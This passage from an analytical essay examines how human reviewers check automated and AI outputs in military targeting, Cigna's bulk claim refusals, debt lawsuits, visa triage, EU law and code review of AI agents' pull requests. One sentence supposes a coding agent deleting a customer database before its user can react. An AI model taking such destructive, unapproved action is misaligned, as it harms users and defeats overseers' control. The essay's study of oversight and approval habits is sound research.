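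Maven can also be used at a slower pace. According to Keating, the United States has used it to pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces. If there were 60 a day, spending half an hour reviewing each one would take 30 hours, or about one working day for four people.

### Two errors in 2026

US officials told reporters that the United States used both Maven and Anthropic's Claude widely in its 2026 bombing campaign in Iran. Keating writes that a targeting mistake there killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, most of them children. In June it was still unclear whether either system had played any part in choosing that target, so the strike is not yet evidence of a failure caused by AI or hurried review.

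AI's role is clearer in a second case. That spring, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the error in the report shortly before the operation, according to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, adds that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and used a language model.

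No machine had authority to fire, and people were involved at every stage. The first person involved let a false claim through, and the report then circulated across the military as ordinary intelligence. Even a careful review by later planners would have rested on a false premise. Biddle's title overstates the evidence, because nobody knows how China would have responded. The operation was planned and was not a reaction to an incoming missile, which gave somebody enough time to discover the mistake.

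### When delay costs lives

Militaries want speed for reasons besides beating a rival. As Keating explains, the Pentagon's early AI projects grew partly out of officers' frustration in Iraq and Afghanistan. The military collected enormous amounts of information but was often too slow to find threats in it, and American troops died as a result. In those cases, sensors were already producing information faster than people could read it.

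Automation can also give people more time to decide. If a warning leaves ten minutes and analysts need eight to interpret it, leaders have two minutes to decide. Software that interprets it in one minute gives them nine. The benefit disappears if commanders still demand a decision within two minutes.

A longer review saves lives if it prevents more deaths than the delay causes. Suppose a mortar crew is killing one person an hour, and ten more minutes of checking would cut the chance of bombing the wrong house and killing the four people in it from 10% to 2%. On average, the delay would cause about 0.17 deaths and the check would prevent 0.32, so waiting would save lives. If the crew were killing three people an hour, the delay would cause 0.5 deaths, and firing immediately would save more. When the target is a suspect asleep at home, a ten-minute delay usually causes almost no deaths. Abraham's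 sources said the Israeli army often struck people at home, where the argument for striking quickly is weakest.

### Rules on human judgement

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from this review if they do not select people as targets.

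The directive thus makes roughly the distinction between missile defence and planned strikes. But it would not have applied to the report on the Chinese ship. It also has little bearing on a system that only recommends targets, because a person still decides to attack, and twenty seconds of review would be enough to keep such a system outside the directive's definition.

Politicians have gone further to keep humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a section of the US defence act for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and a similar understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in late 2024. But a president with six minutes to decide and one recommendation on a screen would still count as a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* objects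 that governments have not agreed what the phrase means or how to enforce it.

Companies have also tried to set limits. Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to stop the whole government from using Anthropic's products. Keating reports that the company wanted to keep its model out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while officials wanted to use it as they saw fit.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Decisions under that treaty require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. By April 2017, 19 governments had called for a ban, and by 2025 more than 120 supported a binding treaty of some kind. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on what such a treaty might contain.

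A treaty could change the payoffs in the two-by-two game only if each side could tell whether the other was obeying it. Altmann and Sauer explain that this is hard because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, no state will let rivals inspect its weapons' software, and a state could switch the software back minutes after an inspection. They favour a "glass box" in each weapon, which would securely record the data that passed between the machine and its operator. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the record, which would show whether a person had given the order and how long they had the evidence in front of them, but not whether they had questioned it.

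## Insurance and government decisions, and what the law asks of the reviewer

Some offices already keep the kind of record that Altmann and Sauer want for weapons. Their computers log how long a reviewer had each case open or how many cases the reviewer cleared in a month. These logs can show that a review was too short, but not that it was good.

### About a second per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna was refusing claims in bulk. Cigna had a list of the diagnoses that justified certain tests. If a patient's diagnosis did not match the test, software marked the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signed off the refusal. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of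 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her a working week of about 40 hours. The system, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), was more than ten years old, and claims were arriving slowly enough for people to read them. Patients had already had the tests, and federal rules generally give employers' health plans 30 days to decide such a claim.

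Cigna would have had to pay for a longer review, though. Five minutes on each of 300,000 claims comes to 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for two months. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, that is $12.50 a claim, and the tests typically cost a few hundred dollars each. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more medical directors.

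Cigna's ordinary procedure was far more expensive. A nurse screened each claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For cheap tests, it made more sense to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, expecting to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. The ordinary procedure would probably have cost more than that, so refusing these claims made financial sense only if the review was very cheap.

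The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that the savings go to employers and other clients. Cigna also said that a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

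The doctor's signature adds nothing if, as Cigna could also argue, experts made the medical judgement when they wrote the list and left little to decide about each claim. And a list can be wrong about a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the records and found the test justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

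Patients sued in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge held that these terms do not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge thought that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

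At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about what the doctors did. He dismissed the claim for the refused benefits themselves. Three of the six patients also lost the right to challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that two patients remained after another left the case in August 2026, that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that the trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

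### Four seconds per lawsuit

A debt collection case got further because computer records showed how long the review took. At the law firm Pressler & Pressler, staff checked each debt for obstacles such as a bankruptcy and generated the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, from a standard form. A lawyer then approved it. He had the complaint against Daniel Bock open for four seconds, according to *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler LLP* (2017). Mondaq's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* reports that he went ahead with 663 of the 673 cases he reviewed that day.

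If each case took four seconds, he finished in 45 minutes. Over an eight-hour day, he could have spent about 43 seconds on each, ten times as long, without any help. Giving each case five minutes would have required seven lawyers working a full day.

In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), the judge saw nothing wrong with automating the preparation. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review a lawyer owes, but held that "a four-second scan is not it". Two federal regulators supported the judge's ruling on appeal, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) reports. The deciding issue on appeal was whether Bock had suffered a harm that a federal court could consider, and in 2017 the lower court ruled for Bock again.

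### Visas sorted by colour

Britain's Home Office used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green for risk before officials decided them. David Bolt, then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), examined how officials treated the ratings and published the results in 2017 in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. The Home Office had handled about 2.9 million applications in 2015/16 and was moving decisions into fewer offices.

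His inspectors interviewed officials, watched them work and looked at how often they granted visas. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes their finding that officials assessed each red application rather than refusing it automatically, and were comfortable recommending a visa if the evidence supported it. The inspectors were less confident about the green applications. Officials granted nearly all of them, and had a "daily expectation" of how many applications to decide. Bolt saw a risk that the tool would in practice be making the decisions.

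Here the time pressure came from a target managers had set. An official who must decide 50 applications in seven and a half hours has nine minutes for each, however quickly the software sorts them. Spending less time on green applications may be sensible, as it was for low-risk scans in the Swedish breast-screening trial. But the Swedish researchers could later find out which women had cancer. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* explains that it is hard to prove that visa refusals are effective, but easier to see when granting visas has led to problems. Someone wrongly refused a visa doesn't come, so the office may never learn of the mistake.

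The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by two campaign groups. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* later found that its replacement appeared to comply with equality law. EIN reports that the visit visa operation had more than 1,400 staff and processed 1.29 million applications in the first nine months of 2022. If a third of the staff were deciding applications, they could have spent about half an hour on each. The Home Office says its current tool only routes applications and does not decide them. But even without recommending a decision, a tool can affect the outcome by determining how long an official looks at a case.

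### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

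The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves everything. In 2018 Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines. Under the guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that supply scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Under this test, having a person sign off on a decision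 is not enough to avoid Article 22.

The judges did not set a threshold for what counts as too strong. A high rate of agreement would not be enough to decide the question, because a court would need to know what happens when the score is wrong. Few organisations measure that.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit, price their health insurance or help officials examine visa applications. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the students in the flight simulation knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its bad advice. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to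 people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as credit and visas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They might not apply to a European version of PxDx, because Cigna describes PxDx as simple code-matching, and the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 does cover such software, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

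Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a minimum review time, a maximum workload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The only number Article 14 sets for reviewers applies to remote biometric systems, such as face recognition. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. The American judges identified reviews that were obviously too short but did not say how long would have been enough.

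A minimum review time would be a crude rule. A radiologist may need only seconds to read a mammogram, while an untrained person could study it for an hour and learn nothing. Reviewers could also satisfy the rule by leaving files open without reading them. Requiring reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors would be harder to evade, and a cap on workload would help them do it.

### Whether requiring a reviewer helps

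Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks most such rules are a mistake. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares what 41 policies expect of people with research on what people can do. He concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person in the loop instead of showing that its algorithm is fit for use. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

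His first claim is too broad. The Swedish radiologists overruled many of the AI's warnings and still found more cancers with it than without it, so the evidence he wants agencies to produce can exist. His second claim fits Cigna well, since for years its refusal letters carried a doctor's signature that suggested an individual medical judgement. But the promise of a human decision also gave patients a way to challenge the system. Bock won because a lawyer was supposed to have reviewed his case, and the remaining claims against Cigna rest largely on its promise of a decision by a medical director.

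In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The Uber crash in Arizona also fits, because prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In the Cigna and Pressler cases, people sued the companies instead. Reviewers are less likely to take the blame where the law holds the organisation responsible for giving them enough time.

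Other scholars defend human review for reasons besides accuracy. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that people should be able to challenge important AI decisions about them, as due process has long allowed them to challenge officials. When applicants challenge a decision, they can also supply facts that nobody thought to put in the file. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be included to correct errors, treat people with dignity, take responsibility or deliberately slow the process down. A reviewer who is bad at one of these jobs may be good at another.

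This is a good argument for appeals but a weak one for approval in batches, where nobody hears from the patient. Appeals also take less of doctors' time than reviewing every case. If 5% of the 300,000 patients had appealed and a doctor had spent half an hour on each appeal, the total would have been 7,500 hours, less than a third of the time needed to give everyone five minutes. But the people who appeal are not necessarily those with the best case. Former Cigna employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it.

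### Buying time

If organisations won't give reviewers enough time voluntarily, a law could require them to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested this for AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

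A rule that binds all rivals would remove one reason to skip the review, as it would for trading firms. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Amodei runs one of those companies, though the wait would delay its work too.

A waiting period gives reviewers more time but does not add reviewers. Six to nine people would need 60 to 90 days just to read what GPT-6 Astra wrote in Artificial Analysis' tests, and judging a model's safety involves much more than reading its output. If reviewers need longer than the waiting period allows, or if new models arrive faster than they can finish, they will have to review less thoroughly or let models through unexamined.

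A fixed waiting period can also pass without anyone doing the review. Cigna had weeks to decide each claim, but by ProPublica's account its doctors spent about a second on each. US merger law partly avoids this problem. Companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days, but if officials ask for more information, the waiting period pauses until the companies supply it. An AI law could do the same, so that a company that withheld its test results would only extend its own wait.

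## Records of review queues: code, preprints and security reports

Software projects keep fuller records of review than insurers or visa offices do. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, and someone with the authority to accept it merges it into the shared code. Websites such as GitHub log when each step happened, who commented and who approved. Researchers can use these logs to see what organisations did when AI gave them more to review.

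### Who reviews agents' code

Most academic studies use AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents wrote on GitHub. Researchers mostly study a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 fairly popular projects, which *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two thirds of these, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote only 459. Between May and October 2026, by contrast, Amplifying counted about 90,500 pull requests from Claude Code each weekday and 28,200 from Codex. AIDev therefore shows how people treated the agents of 2025.

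Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of the 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review. The table, calculated from their counts, also compares agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects.

| Recorded review | All agent pull requests | Agents', same projects | People's, same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
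| By AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| By at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Within the same projects, people reviewed agents' code about as often as they reviewed each other's. The 61% figure is so high because it includes many projects for which the researchers had no human-written pull requests for comparison.

About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted most of the rest as human review, even if the comment only said "thanks". But someone may also have read a change carefully and left no comment.

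*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025, more than half of AI agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to near the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. If growing output simply overwhelmed reviewers, one would expect the share to rise.

For 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. By comparison, 21.5% of human-written pull requests were examined only by their author. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. It is reasonable to count them as a reviewer because they didn't write the code and so read it fresh. It is also reasonable to count them as the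 author because, if they described the task wrongly, they will probably not notice that the agent did the wrong thing.

People also accept agents' changes less often than other people's. The first AIDev paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), gave acceptance rates of 64% for Codex, 49% for Cognition's agent Devin and 35% for GitHub's own agent, all below the human rate. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) suggests that the gap arises because people often merge their own changes without anyone else's approval, rather than because reviewers find more faults in agents' code. In the five projects it studied, 41% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 80% of people's. When somebody other than the author had approved the change, the rates were nearly equal (95% and 96%). Without such approval, only 12% of agents' changes were merged, compared with 61% of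 people's, which their authors usually merged themselves.

If agents' unapproved changes had been merged as often as people's, the agents' overall merge rate would have been about 73%. Most of the gap therefore came from people being free to merge their own work. In one project, a person's deletion of some code was merged, while the same deletion from a bot account stalled waiting for approval.

Many rejections do not really reflect a reviewer's judgment of the code either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which researchers read rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their code did not build or pass its tests.

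### Longer queues

AIDev covers only public projects. The best data on private projects come from companies that sell tools to software teams, and these companies gain if customers believe review is a bottleneck.

LinearB sells software that measures and automates code delivery, including AI code review. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. A quarter of agents' pull requests waited more than 1,055 minutes (over 17 hours) for a reviewer to start, compared with 201 minutes for code written without AI. Teams merged 32.7% of AI pull requests within 30 days and 84.4% of the others.

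LinearB attributes the wait only partly to overload. It also says that companies often give agents low-priority work and that nobody is specifically responsible for getting the result accepted. If so, reviewing that work last may be a sensible use of reviewers' time. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that the content of a submission predicts acceptance well but is of little use for predicting how long merging will take, which suggests that the wait depends heavily on when reviewers are free.

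Faros sells a platform for tracking what AI coding tools cost and produce. Its 2025 study, summarised in Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, covered 1,255 teams and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers merged 98% more pull requests and review time rose by 91%. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covered more than 4,000 teams. Merges per developer rose by only 16%, while the average time in review tripled and the median rose by 441.5%. The two studies cover different sets of teams, so the difference between their results does not show a trend.

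Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it times the average time each one spends there. For the first study, that gives nearly four times as many pull requests under review at any moment (1.98 × 1.91), if the 91% is an average. For the second, it gives about three and a half times as many. Developers with that many unfinished changes have to keep switching between them, and Faros found that they worked on 67% more pull requests a day.

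Programmers usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and later merge it into the main branch, from which the company releases its product. CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing of code, reported in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) that the median team ran 15% more automated checks on feature branches in September 2025 than a year earlier, but 7% fewer on the main branch. About 29% of the checks on main branches failed. Its *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that activity on the main branch was level with the year before and that the failure rate had fallen to about 23%.

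This is consistent with code piling up before release. But CircleCI counts automated runs, not human reviews, so its data can't be used to distinguish a shortage of reviewers from a shortage of working code. The busiest 5% of teams increased their main-branch runs by 26%, so the backlog is avoidable, although nobody knows whether those teams reviewed as carefully as before.

### Lighter review

A queue can also shorten because people look less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

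| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on specific lines also fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people stop looking hard after many uneventful reviews.

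Yu and colleagues may be right that reviewers became less careful, but their data don't settle it. All the agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, equally careful reviewers would have approved more of it and commented less. Yu and colleagues argue that careful reviewers would have kept commenting as much, but reviewers usually comment only when they have something to say, so fewer comments are weak evidence of less effort. They also report that a reviewer's experience predicts approval better than the calendar date does, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

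This study seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found human review becoming more common. Both could be true, since Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anybody reviewed a change, while this study measured what frequent reviewers did when reviewing. More changes may be getting a human review while each review is lighter. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code, which suggests more effort.

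In LinearB's data, at the 75th percentile, pull requests written with AI's help were 2.6 times as large as those written without it (408 lines versus 157), but took 23% less time from the start of review to merging. LinearB suggests that reviewers may be scanning for obvious problems. One engineering leader in its survey said that more code was reaching users through "rubber stamping".

Salesforce saw a similar pattern in its own records. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, its engineers report that AI increased the volume of code by about 30%, while the time people spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off and in some cases fell. They took this as a sign that reviewers were giving up on changes too big to follow. The company responded with a tool that groups related edits, so that reviewers can judge what each group is meant to do instead of reading file after file. To find out whether the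 tool works, Salesforce would need to compare how many faults reviewers catch with and without it.

In the 2026 Faros study, pull requests merged without any human or automated review rose by 31.3%. Faros thinks this happened because reviewers could not keep up, not because companies decided to skip review. But Faros gives no starting level, so the rise could be from 3% to 4% of merges or from 30% to 39%. If the figure measures the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share of merges, part of the rise comes from the 16% increase in merges.

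Faros's figures on the consequences are even harder to interpret. It reports 58% more incidents (such as outages) a month, and 243% more incidents per merged pull request. If the number of developers stayed the same, 58% more incidents and 16% more merges would mean only about 36% more incidents per merge. The mismatch may arise because the averages come from different teams, or because a few teams with extreme changes dominate them. Either way, the figures are a poor basis for estimating how much harm lighter review has done.

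### Approving each step or watching

Pull request reviewers see finished work, but coding agents also ask for approval while they work. Claude Code normally asks its user before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic, which sells the agent, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests.

Like the 98% rate at which reviewers approved a machine's recommendations, this approval rate does not measure how many bad requests were approved. Most requests are probably harmless, since an agent fixing a bug has to open files and run tests.

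Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Users seem to move from approving each step to supervising the agent as it runs. If they were merely becoming careless, they would probably interrupt less. Some of the increase in interruptions is bound to follow from this change, because a user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, while one who lets it run has to interrupt. People who use the agent 750 times may also have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

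Whether this is sensible depends on what the agent can do before its user reacts. If it spends ten minutes editing a copy of the code, the user can read the result and throw it away. If it deletes a customer database, the user can only interrupt it too late. In their report on multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues advise keeping human review for irreversible actions, which would suit coding agents well. Anthropic's auto mode goes some way towards this by having another model judge which actions are too risky to allow, though that model can be wrong.

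### Limits on submission

A service open to everyone has less control over how much it receives than a company has over how much its staff produce. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, uses volunteer moderators to check that submissions are suitable. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

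Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. That was about 4% more than in September, and doubling in two years means growing by about 3% a month, so October's rise shows no sign that the cap slowed submissions. One month is too little to judge the cap by, since submissions might have risen further without it. But there is reason to expect a small effect, because the limit applies to the person who submits, and papers usually have several authors. Five colleagues who take turns submitting could post ten papers a month. The cap also does little when many people each submit slightly more, though it does stop a single person from flooding the moderators.

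The curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026 to reduce the incentive to submit them. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and a small team maintains it. The project had paid people who reported real flaws since 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many of the false reports were confident, detailed and written by AI.

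Stenberg had earlier explained that each report occupies three or four people for half an hour or more. If three people spend half an hour each, a report takes 1.5 person-hours. The team then spends 10 person-hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports are real, and 30 when 5% are. It had to spend this time even if it eventually recognised most false reports, because any report might have been genuine.

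Ending the payments removes the incentive to send worthless reports, but it also removes a reason for skilled people to look for flaws. In 2025 a security researcher sent curl a list of possible problems he had found with AI tools, and it led to dozens of fixes. The list was useful largely because someone competent had run the tools and chosen what to send, so part of the checking was done before it reached curl.

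### Machine triage and security flaws

More organisations now use AI for some of that early checking. In the 2026 Faros study, AI agents reviewed 25% of pull requests, up from none in the previous study. It is less clear whether this reduces people's work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% and abandoned 35% of the agent-written pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% and 22% of those that only people had reviewed. Projects may have left the less important changes to AI, but many of the AI reviewers' comments were also of little use.

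AI has lengthened the queue of potential security flaws waiting for people to deal with them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. The model found potential flaws far faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic hired professionals to check each report before it went to a project's maintainers. It said that month that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found so far.

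After a flaw was discovered, people still had to confirm that it was real, maintainers had to write and test a repair, and users had to install it. Releasing all the findings at once would have moved the queue from Anthropic's contractors to volunteers such as curl's maintainers. Machine triage can at least put the queue in a better order. The contractors checked 198 reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. If the model is as accurate on the rest, maintainers can start with the worst flaws, though a rating error could leave a serious one near the bottom of the queue.

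The backlog is also hard to measure, because no one yet knows which unchecked findings are real flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but could not tell from public evidence how much better it was at finding them in practice.

A backlog of security flaws is more urgent than a backlog of pull requests because attackers may be searching the same code for them. On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

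News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This reduced service but gave them more time, much as pausing trading does for an exchange. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no known mass exploitation. That may be because the precautions worked, attackers were slower than people feared, or some break-ins had not yet come to light.

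### Errors that nobody found

Even a complete log can mislead readers about who did what. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology start-up where coding agents worked through employees' accounts, so an action under a person's name might have been an agent's. An approval may also refer to an earlier version of the code, because GitHub cancels approvals after a change only if the project has turned on that protection. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes a similar gap in AIDev, which does not distinguish agents that started work by themselves from those that a person had called on.

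Better record-keeping could fix these problems, but it could not reveal errors that every reviewer missed, because an approved change with a hidden fault looks the same in the log as a sound one. Some faults surface later as bugs or break-ins, but often only after months, and there is rarely a record of who reviewed the code and how carefully. A team that starts looking harder for errors will also record more of them, so a rising count can mean that review has improved.

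An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by giving a random sample of work to two people who do not see each other's comments. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also catches half of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4. The method assumes that one reviewer's misses are independent of the other's. If some errors are hard for everybody to see, both reviewers will find mostly the easy ones, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.
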